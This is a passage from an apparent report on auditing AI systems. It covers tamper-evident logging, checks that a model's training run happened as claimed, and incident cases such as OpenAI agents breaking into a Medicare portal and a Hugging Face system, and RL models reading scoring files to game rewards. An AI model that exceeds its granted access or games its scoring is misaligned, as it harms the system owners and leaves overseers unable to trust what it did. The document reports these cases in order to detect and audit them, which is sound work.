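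Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models during tests and raises an alarm if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said this had allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is one case, described by the company itself, but the delay was much shorter than the 83 days before the Medicare email.

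The amount of detail in OpenAI's accounts also varied. In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI disclosed that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. According to the public statement quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Both accounts could be true, but an investigator with only the public statement would not know to look for a file the agent had created.

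### Two car crashes

Investigators of crashes involving automated cars have faced similar problems for longer. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The car had recorded the crash, and Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. But the company left the dragging out of its early written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

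What Cruise showed officials in meetings is less clear. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video but had connection problems in some meetings, and that they had failed to tell officials about the dragging.

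Even by Cruise's own account, officials watching the recording on a video call had to notice the most important few seconds themselves. An auditor should ask for a copy of the complete recording and a written description of what happened. If the description omits something visible in the recording, the auditor learns how the company reports incidents as well as what happened in the crash.

Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. In a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department that November, it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

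In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the parties disputed whether crash data still existed. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran off the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent a package of crash data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. When lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family asked for the data, Tesla said it couldn't find any. The *Washington Post* reported that the lawyers then hired a hacker, who examined a copy of the memory from the car's computer and found traces showing that the car had created and sent the package. Tesla later located the data on its servers. It said it had made a mistake and denied hiding anything.

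In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. The jury was deciding whether Tesla was liable for the crash, so its verdict does not settle why the company had failed to find the data.

The lawyers could challenge Tesla's answer because they had access to the car. An employer whose hiring tool runs on the vendor's servers has no comparable device to examine. If the vendor says a log no longer exists, the employer may need records from the cloud company hosting the servers to check that claim.

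### Finding a second source

| Case | Who held the main records | Who chose what outsiders saw | Independent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI, which supplied more after the researchers asked | Hugging Face's own investigation |
| Medicare | OpenAI, with server logs at Services Australia | OpenAI, in its email | The server logs and the agency's own security tests |
| Cruise | Cruise | Cruise, until California asked for the full video | Another government agency |
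| Tesla | Tesla | Tesla, until the lawyers had the car's memory examined | Traces in the car's memory |

An auditor should find out early who else might have recorded an event and ask them to preserve their records. If the event is a job applicant's rejection, the employer, the company hosting the software, or the applicant's email provider could have records. Each may contain only a time or a version number, but even one such detail can expose a gap in the vendor's log. Ideally, the auditor should collect these records before showing the vendor what they contain.

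These cases became public because a victim noticed an attack, a company sent an email, officials shared what they knew, or a family could pursue a lawsuit, so they cannot be used to estimate how often companies withhold records or investigations succeed. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and most have not produced a detailed public report. If a system kept no useful log, there may be too little evidence to write such a report.

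Australia's government has accepted recommendations to make AI companies report such incidents immediately and plans to introduce legislation in 2027, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Mandatory reporting should reveal more cases.

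## Proving that a record has not been altered or left incomplete

Companies that must report incidents will write the reports from their own records. A company can misuse those records in several ways to mislead an auditor. Most of the same problems can also arise by accident, for example when a disk fills up or someone copies the wrong folder.

| What the record holder does | Example with the hiring tool | What could expose it |
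|---|---|---|
| Invents | Adds a bias test that nobody ran | An outside record that should match but doesn't exist |
| Alters | Changes an applicant's rank from 85 to 15 | A hash chain, if an outsider holds a later fingerprint |
| Deletes | Removes a rejected applicant's entry | The same |
| Backdates | Writes a risk assessment in December and dates it March | An outside timestamp |
| Omits | Never logs the CVs that the software skipped | Records kept by someone else |
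| Selects | Shows only the best of five test runs | A proof that search results are complete, or a sample the auditor chooses |
| Substitutes | Hands over records of version 3.2 while customers use 3.4 | A check on the version that customers are using |

### Linking each entry to the one before

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

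In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

where eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ is its fingerprint, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software starts from a fixed value. Ojewale and colleagues use the word "GENESIS" in their program for audit trails.

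Three entries from the refund agent's log might look like this, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sub-agent returns customer C-240 | GENESIS | 7a1c |
| 2 | Agent requests €180 refund to C-240 | 7a1c | d94e |
| 3 | Payment service accepts the refund | d94e | 05b8 |

Suppose someone changes C-240 to C-204 in the second entry to hide the mistake. The auditor recalculates the entry's fingerprint and gets 61f3, which doesn't match the d94e in the log. The forger could replace d94e with 61f3, but the third entry still contains d94e as the previous fingerprint, so the mismatch would move to the third entry.

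A forger who controls the whole file can also recalculate the third and last fingerprint, because the formula is public. This takes a fraction of a second and leaves a chain with no mismatches. The auditor can detect the forgery only by comparing the fingerprint in the file with a copy of the original, 05b8, kept somewhere the forger couldn't reach.

The program by Ojewale and colleagues replays the chain and reports how many entries it checked and where it found the first mismatch. They write that auditors can use such a check to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. That claim is too strong unless an outside party holds the last fingerprint, because if a forger removes the final 50 entries, the rest still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding signatures and outside timestamps. They don't report how fast the program runs or whether it loses entries.

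### Changing the key

A company can also mix a secret key into each fingerprint, so that a forger without the key can't recalculate the chain. The weakness is that a hacker who takes over the computer will find the key there. Bellare and Yee (2001) developed a defence against this, which they had first described in a 1997 technical report. The computer regularly replaces the key and destroys the old one. A simple version calculates each day's key from the day before:

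kₜ₊₁ = H(kₜ)

Hash functions work in only one direction, so a hacker who breaks in on day 10 and finds k₁₀ can't work back to k₉. An auditor who has kept the first key safe can calculate the rest and check every entry. The entries also need numbers so that the auditor notices if one is missing.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method of protecting logs that takes little computation. An attacker who captures the machine can't read entries from before the break-in, and can't change or destroy them without detection. Later entries aren't protected, because the attacker controls the machine that writes them.

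Changing keys works best against someone who gains control of a system after the records were written. In the Hugging Face case, it could have shown whether OpenAI's agents altered any messages from before they took over the system that stored their message board. But a company that plans to cheat from the start can keep a secret copy of the first key and use it to rewrite the whole record later.

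### Finding one entry among a million

Checking a hash chain means reading every entry between two points, which is slow for a large log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) avoids this by using a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs.

Suppose a log has eight entries, each with its own fingerprint. The software joins neighbouring fingerprints and calculates a new one for each pair, which gives four. It repeats this to get two, then a single fingerprint called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company supplies the entry and three fingerprints: one for entry 4, one for the pair 1–2 and one for the group 5–8. The auditor calculates the fingerprint of entry 3, combines it with the other three in the same way, and checks that the result matches the root.

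Doubling the size of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. A proof for a log of a million entries therefore needs about 20 fingerprints, since a million is about 2²⁰, and these take up 640 bytes with SHA-256. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report a proof of 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Their prototype processed 1,750 events per second on one processor core.

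A second kind of proof compares the roots from two dates and shows that the later log still contains everything in the earlier one. Without it, a company could rewrite the log from an old entry onward. Even with valid proofs, the company could give the auditor one history and the regulator another, so the auditor and regulator need to compare the roots they received.

The tree can also store labels for each entry, such as the model version, so that a company can prove its search results include every matching entry. This would be useful when a company selects the evidence, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face investigation. However, the proof covers only entries that were logged with the right labels.

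Crosby and Wallach describe a similar method for deletion. With it, a hiring vendor could delete applicants' entries after an agreed period and still prove that it had deleted nothing else. This would reduce the conflict between keeping evidence and protecting personal data. They stress that somebody has to ask for all these proofs, because a company can safely tamper with any entry it knows nobody will check.

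### Getting a timestamp from outside

A company can prove that a log existed by a certain time by sending its root hash to a timestamping service. The service adds the time and signs the result without seeing the log. A vendor that writes a risk assessment in December can't get a March timestamp for it, although it could have written a false assessment in March and had that stamped.

An outside clock also helps if someone steals a signing key, because the thief could sign a forged record and backdate it to before the theft. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) therefore proposes judging such records by when a public log received them and ignoring the date written in them.

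In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a combination of these methods. Their program links each entry to the previous one, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 events and posts a fingerprint based on each tree's root to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and recorded how often the program detected the changes.

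| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With blockchain posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because, in this design, each entry's fingerprint is stored in the next entry, and nothing follows the last one. The perfect scores show that the program works as designed, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform against real attackers, since the researchers chose the attacks themselves. The researchers also note that catching someone who cuts off the end of a log after a break-in requires a copy stored elsewhere.

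The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Storing 100,000 events would take about 51 megabytes. Posting their fingerprints would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Both prices are projections from a test network with assumed fees, and most of the events in the experiments were artificial.

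Posting more often costs more but leaves less time to tamper unnoticed. At one event per second, if the company posts after every 100 events, someone could alter a recent entry unnoticed for up to 100 seconds, or longer if the company delays a posting.

Most auditors probably don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the options they compared, only a blockchain works when the parties haven't agreed in advance whom to trust. They accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for a company that already has an agreed auditor, though they didn't test one. A hiring vendor could email its log's latest root to the auditor every night. The vendor would still need to keep the log, because a root without the entries proves only that a log existed.

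The system also encrypts each entry separately, so a company can decrypt three of 1,000 entries for an auditor without revealing the rest. This protects confidential data, but the auditor should choose the entries. Otherwise the company could pick three flattering ones and prove that they are genuine.

### Signing by protected hardware

Some chips hold a signing key that the machine's owner can't easily extract. The chip can use this key to sign a statement containing the fingerprint of the running program, a process called remote attestation. An auditor can compare that fingerprint with the fingerprint of the published logging program. A match is evidence that the company has not swapped in a program that skips entries.

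Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the software that handles an agent's tool calls on hardware that supports attestation, but they haven't built this. It would be an improvement, because an auditor now has to trust the company to send every action through the recorder. The auditor would instead have to trust the chip and its maker, and someone could still steal the chip's key.

Crosby and Wallach add that this approach depends on the hardware resisting an attacker with complete physical access. The company under audit often has that access, unless it rents the machine from a cloud provider. Ghanem and Al-Bander give records from protected hardware their highest grade, which seems right for proving where a record came from. But the chip signs whatever data it receives, even if that data is incorrect, such as a wrong customer number.

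### Entries that never reach the log

All these methods protect an entry only once it is in the log. They preserve a false entry as well as a true one, and an event that nobody logged leaves no broken link. For example, if a hiring tool automatically writes "reviewed by recruiter" whenever it sends a rejection, every fingerprint in the log could be valid even if the recruiter never opened the CV.

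Logs can also lose entries by accident. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested what happens when several programs write to the same log at once.

| Programs writing at once | Entries lost before the fix | Entries lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The test also left 12 lines partly written, and the software that read the log skipped damaged lines without a warning. When the same system handled actions one at a time, it recorded every required step. A vendor that tested its log with a single user could therefore get a perfect result, even though the log could lose almost a third of its entries when many people used the system at once.

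Jing fixed the problem by letting only one program write at a time and making it wait until each entry was safely on the disk. Each write then took about 4.5 times as long. This is one person's experiment on one Windows computer, so other systems may lose many more entries or none.

An auditor can run a similar test in an afternoon, for example by having eight programs each write 1,000 numbered entries and counting how many of the 8,000 arrive. The programs need to number the entries before sending them. If the log assigns the numbers on arrival, the surviving entries will have no gaps in their numbering, and a hash chain built from them will be valid even if other entries were lost.

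### Matching the log with outside records

An auditor looking for events that a company never logged needs a record from someone else. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The audit tests a more precise claim, that a person approved the recipient and the attachment before each email with an attachment went out in March. Three programs keep relevant records: the agent, a server that issues permissions, and a gateway that handles all outgoing mail.

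One email has a confirmation in the agent's chat window and a delivery record at the gateway, but the server's log shows no permission for it. If that log is complete, this email alone disproves the claim. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour, so the auditor can't tell whether that email complied.

Supporting the claim takes much more evidence than disproving it. The auditor would need a complete gateway log for March and a matching permission for every email in it. Even then, an email sent outside the gateway would not appear in the log.

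Zhao recommends matching the agent's log and the delivery record in both directions. A delivery with no log entry shows that the log is incomplete, while an entry with no delivery may be made up or may record a failed attempt. Both records need enough detail for this to work. Zhao points out that AIMS, a draft internet standard for agents' permissions, requires a log to name the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum might show that the agent sent 40 emails but not where any of them went.

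Outside records would be more useful if the organisations that hold them signed them at the time. In Sello, Figuera's proposed system, any service that receives a request from an agent signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and adds it to a public log. The receipt contains the time, the result, and fingerprints of the request and response.

In the refund case, the payment service's receipt would contain the fingerprint of a request that names C-240. If someone at the shop later changed the number to C-204 in the shop's log, the fingerprint of the logged request would no longer match the one in the receipt. Neither the agent nor the company running it could forge a new receipt, because only the payment service has the signing key.

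Receipts don't guarantee a complete record either. A service could collude with the company or fail to issue a receipt, and an agent that never contacts a participating service leaves none. Figuera also acknowledges that services currently have no reason to take part. For now, auditors will mostly have to rely on ordinary outside records, such as bank statements and email logs, or on unintended ones, such as the traces in the crashed Tesla's memory.

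### How many receipts to check

If a share p of events is missing from a log, the chance that n randomly chosen outside receipts expose at least one gap is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1% of events missing and 300 receipts, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Share of events missing | Receipts needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 7% | 42 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The first row matches the hiring vendor's test, in which 280 of 4,000 applications had no score. If the tool skipped live applications at the same rate, an auditor would probably find at least one skipped application by checking 42 confirmation emails from the job site against the tool's log.

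Sampling is much worse at finding a single hidden event. If a company has deleted one entry from a log of 100,000, a sample of 300 receipts has a 0.3% chance of including the receipt for that entry. An auditor investigating one applicant's complaint should ask for that applicant's receipt.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor draws the receipts at random and gets them directly from the outside organisation, because a vendor that could choose the receipts would pick ones it knew were in its log. It further assumes that missing events are as likely as logged events to have a receipt. This would be false if, for example, long CVs crashed the job site before it could send a confirmation.

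When both sets of records are electronic and share an identifier, a computer can compare every record, so the auditor need not sample. Sampling is more useful when a person has to examine each match, or when the outside organisation will release only a few hundred records. The auditor should investigate each apparent gap before reporting it, since a wrong clock or a mistyped number can look like a missing entry.

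### Checking which model customers use

A vendor could keep perfect records of a model that no customer uses, so an auditor can start by calculating the fingerprint of the audited model file and comparing it with the one in the deployment log. This catches honest mix-ups between versions, but a dishonest vendor could log the audited model's fingerprint while running another model. Attestation would be stronger evidence if the protected software calculated the fingerprint of the model it had loaded.

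Zhao argues that to confirm a deployed agent is the documented one, the auditor needs to compare the versions of its model, its tool descriptions and its controls, such as approval rules. If the shop raised the limit for human approval from €100 to €500, the refund agent would act differently even with the same model. A draft guide from NIST, the American standards agency, covers only the documentation of datasets and models, so a company could follow it without recording this change.

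An auditor without access to the servers might run 200 CVs through the audited copy, then submit the same CVs through an ordinary customer's account and compare the results. Using a customer's account matters because a vendor that recognised the auditor's requests could send them to the audited version. With a simple scoring model, the two sets of scores should be nearly identical if the versions match. With a language model, the auditor would have to repeat each request and compare the range of scores.

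The vendor might also send only some customers' requests to another, perhaps cheaper, model. If it did this at random for 10% of requests, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one of 30 requests reached the other model. The auditor would notice only if the two models scored that CV differently, so it helps to include CVs likely to reveal small differences, such as those with long career breaks.

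Different scores are good evidence of a different model or configuration, once the auditor has ruled out random variation. Matching scores are weaker evidence that the model and configuration are the same, because two different models could give the same scores for all 200 CVs but not for the next one. Even a matching fingerprint only identifies the model, so the auditor needs the training-run record to find out what data the vendor trained it on.

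## Training-run records as evidence of how a model was made

Nobody can recover a complete list of training data from a finished model, so an auditor who wants to know how a developer made the model relies heavily on records of the training run. A large run can last for months, while the software and staff produce several kinds of record.

| Record | Question it can help answer | What it leaves open |
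|---|---|---|
| Data list, with a fingerprint of each file | Were the test applications also in the training data? | Whether the developer used data that isn't on the list |
| Code version | How did the software filter and process the data? | Whether this was the code that ran |
| Settings | Could someone else repeat the run? | Whether staff changed them halfway through |
| Random seed, a number that fixes the random choices | In what order did the model see the data? | The order itself, if the data or code is missing |
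| Checkpoints | What could the model do in March? | What happened between two checkpoints |
| Loss curve, which plots prediction errors over time | When did training go wrong or restart? | The cause |
| Hardware hours | Was there enough computing power for the claimed run? | What the hardware was calculating |
| Decision notes | Who changed the plan, and why? | Reasons that nobody wrote down |

Software produces most of these automatically. Decision notes exist only if someone takes the trouble to write them.

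Meta published an unusually full set of training records in May 2022 with OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The model card in *OPT* (2022) names the training algorithm and refers readers to the paper and a public code repository for more. The repository included a logbook in which engineers recorded problems and their responses. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months. When the loss rose sharply, staff returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model.

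An auditor who had only the planned settings would have the wrong learning rate for parts of the run. The logbook shows the rates actually used and why they differed from the plan. But the people who did the work wrote it, and a reader can't confirm from it that they trained only on the data they listed.

### A run that others can replay

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a model whose training outsiders can check step by step. The model has 1.61 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Their company, Gensyn, trained it on 400 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific text. Gensyn released the data, the training code, the random seed, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a fingerprint of the model's state after each step.

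Engineering problems split the run's 80,957 steps into seven segments. After each interruption, the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint and compared the fingerprints of the repeated steps with the originals. The software also skipped ten steps after two batches of data produced unusually large changes. An auditor can find all of this in the record and explain the kink in the training curve without having to ask about it.

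### Does the computing power add up?

An auditor can test some claims about training with arithmetic. A common rule puts the number of operations at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 covers about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how to adjust the model.

Suppose a developer claims to have trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. That would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do at most about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and a well-run project might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the run should have taken about 4.4 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip).

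If the hardware log lists only 2 million, the chips would have had to run at 88% of their maximum, which is implausibly high for a run of this size. The auditor should ask for an explanation, and several would be innocent:

- The developer used 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's maximum speed and bring the required utilisation down to 44%.
- Part of the run took place on another cluster with its own log.
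- The developer started from an existing model and trained it for fewer tokens.
- The model activates only some of its parameters for each token, so N should be smaller.

The claim about the tokens may also be false. A log with 8 million hours would need explaining too, because the extra hours could come from failed attempts, slow software, or training that the developer hasn't disclosed.

OPEN-1B shows how such a discrepancy can be resolved. By the rule, training took about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations. Gensyn used 48 H100s for 27.8 days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours, which implies that the chips ran at 3.4% of their maximum speed. The paper reports around 5%. However, the 5.1% in its speed tests comes from runs without fingerprinting. Fingerprinting every step cut the speed by about 22%, which lowers the figure to 4.0%. The speed tests also imply about 11.3 billion operations per token, while the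 rule gives 9.7 billion because it leaves out some of the model's work. These two differences account for the whole gap.

The check is reliable only if its inputs are accurate, and these usually all come from the developer. A cloud provider's invoice or an electricity bill would be better evidence of the hours. Even if the number of operations is correct, the run could have used the wrong data.

### Re-running part of the training

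Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to check the training steps. During training, the developer saves a series of checkpoints, a record of the data used between them, signatures of that data, and the training settings. A verifier later loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the saved checkpoint.

The verifier can save effort by repeating only a random sample of the intervals. Sampling is likely to expose widespread falsification but would probably miss a single false interval.

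The comparison is another weakness. Even an honest rerun usually gives slightly different numbers, so the verifier has to accept results that are close enough. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the comparison reduces a whole model to one distance, and that several different checkpoints may fall within the allowed distance. A dishonest developer can try to exploit this tolerance.

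Later papers showed that forged proofs can pass verification. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that researchers found systemic vulnerabilities in proof-of-learning, and that fixing them fully depends on a better understanding of the mathematics of training. It lists robustness against cheating as an open problem.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud responded with two additional checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer commits to a random seed before training, so it can't search afterwards for random choices that make a forged run look right. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data it is supposed to have just seen, because models temporarily overfit to recent examples. A vendor's claim that a checkpoint had just processed 10,000 CVs from nurses looks doubtful if the checkpoint predicts them no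 better than CVs it hasn't reached yet. Choi and colleagues report that their checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

The overfitting test works less well when a developer adds something to the declared data, because the model has still seen the declared CVs and does well on them. Liu and Sharma (2026) tested this in *Training Witnesses* and found that the method could not reliably detect additions.

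A developer could also hand over a flawless record of one training run and not disclose another. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) addresses this with a plan for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in memory. If an inspector later retrieved a snapshot, the developer would have to produce records proving which training run it came from. Authorities would also track chip sales so nobody could build up a large stock outside the system.

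This is only a design, and it needs a version of proof-of-learning that withstands cheating. But it would fix a problem that better logs can't, because the snapshot would exist whether or not the developer chose to record the run.

### Why a rerun gives different numbers

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 at each step and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then rounds 1.008 up to 1.01.

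A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders, so their results can differ slightly. Donaghy and colleagues list other causes of differences between chips. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's normally keep them. The same random seed can also produce different random numbers on different chips. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so small differences can grow.

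Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found a way round this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The developer calculates with more digits than the model needs and then rounds, which removes most of the differences. A number that lies almost exactly between two rounded values could still be rounded up on one machine and down on another, so the developer records the direction and the auditor rounds the same way. The researchers got identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

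Gensyn instead rewrote the calculations so that every chip does them in the same order. Any difference from the published fingerprint is therefore meaningful, and a forger has no allowed margin of error to exploit. But training cost about five times as much as with standard software. Gensyn could afford only a tenth of the training data used for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, and OPEN-1B had a lower average score on standard tests (25.4 against 31.9).

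Replaying the whole run would take a single H100 about 2.4 years at the speed Gensyn measured, so the company wants many volunteers to check a few steps each. One step would take about 15 minutes on an H100. Since Gensyn saved a checkpoint only every 100 steps, someone checking a particular step might first have to replay up to 99 others. The paper doesn't report how many steps outsiders have checked. RepOps, the software library used for the exact calculations, is also proprietary, which fits poorly with the aim of not having to trust the developer.

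An auditor who has the same type of machine needs much less. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that making results repeatable on one set of hardware added 1.6% to 8.2% to training time in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The overhead can be much higher with some ways of splitting a model across chips.

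Liu and Sharma reduce the computation in another way. During training, their system records a short fingerprint of the model after every step and replays a random 1% of the steps. In tests with models of up to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long with the system. It almost always detected data that had been substituted, added or removed in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model.

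The false data was spread evenly over the run, which makes it easier to catch. A developer who put all the undeclared data into a single step would face only a 1% chance of having that step replayed, though the model might forget the data during later training. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on the developer's own computers. Auditors should be wary of that assumption if they don't trust the company.

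### Proofs that keep the data secret

Most of these methods require the developer to show someone its data or checkpoints. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests using proof-of-learning to check that a model used only licensed data, but notes that commercial concerns may make developers reluctant.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs in two stages. The developer first publishes fingerprints of its dataset and finished model, with a proof that training on that dataset produced that model. An auditor then submits a question about the data or the model as a program, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it ran the program correctly on the same data and model.

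| Audit question | System | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do any training images resemble a copyright holder's work? | Classifier trained on 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
| Does the system rank a film lower than it should? | Film recommender | $0.42 for a rough answer, $10.59 for a more precise one |
| How would recommendations change with different inputs? | The same recommender, trained twice | $8,456 |

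For an image classifier, proving one training step on a single picture took between 26 and 328 seconds. Checking a proof takes about a hundredth of a second, so the developer does nearly all the computation.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with the $13 million that a large American company pays for an average financial audit. The comparison favors their method because their recommender was trained on only about 900,000 film ratings. The method also reveals the model's architecture, and it doesn't protect against tampering with the data before the developer publishes the fingerprint. For example, a vendor of hiring software could prove that it trained its model on a particular file of CVs even if half the birth dates in the file were wrong.

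Training is much harder to prove for language models. The nearest results concern fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model, often by training a small add-on and leaving the rest fixed. Many hiring vendors do this. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes it as the natural starting point for proofs of training, because only the small add-on changes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that one system, VeriLoRA, takes about 250 seconds to prove a single step for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, a vendor that fine-tuned for 2,000 steps would need almost six days to prove it, which is slow but not unreasonable. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties such proofs to a dataset that the developer has committed to in advance.

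*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by proving a checkpoint's test performance instead of its training. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint does on them. Because the auditor chooses the questions after the commitment, the developer can't train the model to answer them. The proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion, counting only the parts of the calculation that the prototype covers.

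An auditor could use this to compare a secret model's errors on older and younger applicants' CVs. It would test the model without letting the auditor see it, but would reveal nothing about where the training data came from.

### When the model produces its own training data

A list of datasets is a poor record of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An auditor would also need the tasks, the scoring program or model, the attempts and the scores.

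Some projects let outside computers generate the attempts, so they need ways to check work from strangers. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), each computer sends a compact record of its internal calculations along with the text. The project can check the work up to 100 times faster than the computer produced it. It can also check a random sample, which makes cheating on any attempt risky because nobody knows which ones it will pick. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) describes a check that needs less computation. The training software recalculates which word the model should have chosen at each point and normally accepts an attempt only if at least 90% of the less predictable choices match. The thresholds are still provisional.

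These checks show that the right model produced the text, but not whether the scores rewarded the right behaviour. A model can learn to get high scores by cheating. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes how its developers looked for this during training. Every one to three days, they examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 sets of tasks. They searched for attempts to read the scoring program's files, and for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant the model was giving one stock answer. For the three best sessions in each set, they rebuilt the model's work from its edit history to see what it did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

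An outside auditor could repeat all of these searches if the developer kept the raw logs. Summary scores would be useless for this, because a successful cheat raises them.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) uses a hash chain to record every action and every change to the model in small reinforcement learning experiments. An early version of the method included a label and a counter in the fingerprints, so two runs with identical training produced different ones. Auditors should therefore find out what a fingerprint covers before they treat a mismatch as evidence of tampering. The paper also says that a passed check does not certify the original training process or prove that the logging software recorded events accurately.

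### Frontier models

None of the replay or proof methods has a published trial at frontier scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. That is roughly 10,000 times as many as OPEN-1B took.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that such runs could still become verifiable. In their design, the developer commits to its data, architecture and starting model before training and publishes fingerprints of intermediate results during training. An auditor's device copies and fingerprints the traffic between computers in the data centre. The auditor picks random steps, and the developer proves that its declared procedure produced both the published fingerprints and the observed traffic. Without the device, a developer could invent a consistent set of fingerprints for a run that never took place.

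They estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run. An earlier estimate for zero-knowledge proofs of training was an increase by a factor of about 500,000. They think a working prototype is about three years away and list 13 unsolved problems. Most of the design's costs are projections. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters at a time, both of which are common among leading models.

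Auditors can already check whether a claimed training time is plausible for a run as large as Llama 3.1 405B's. That model was trained on 16,384 H100s, and at 40% utilisation the run would have taken about 68 days. If a developer claimed to have finished a run of that size in 30 days on the same number of H100s, an auditor could question the claim without seeing any training data.

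## Medical devices and aircraft approved on the maker's file

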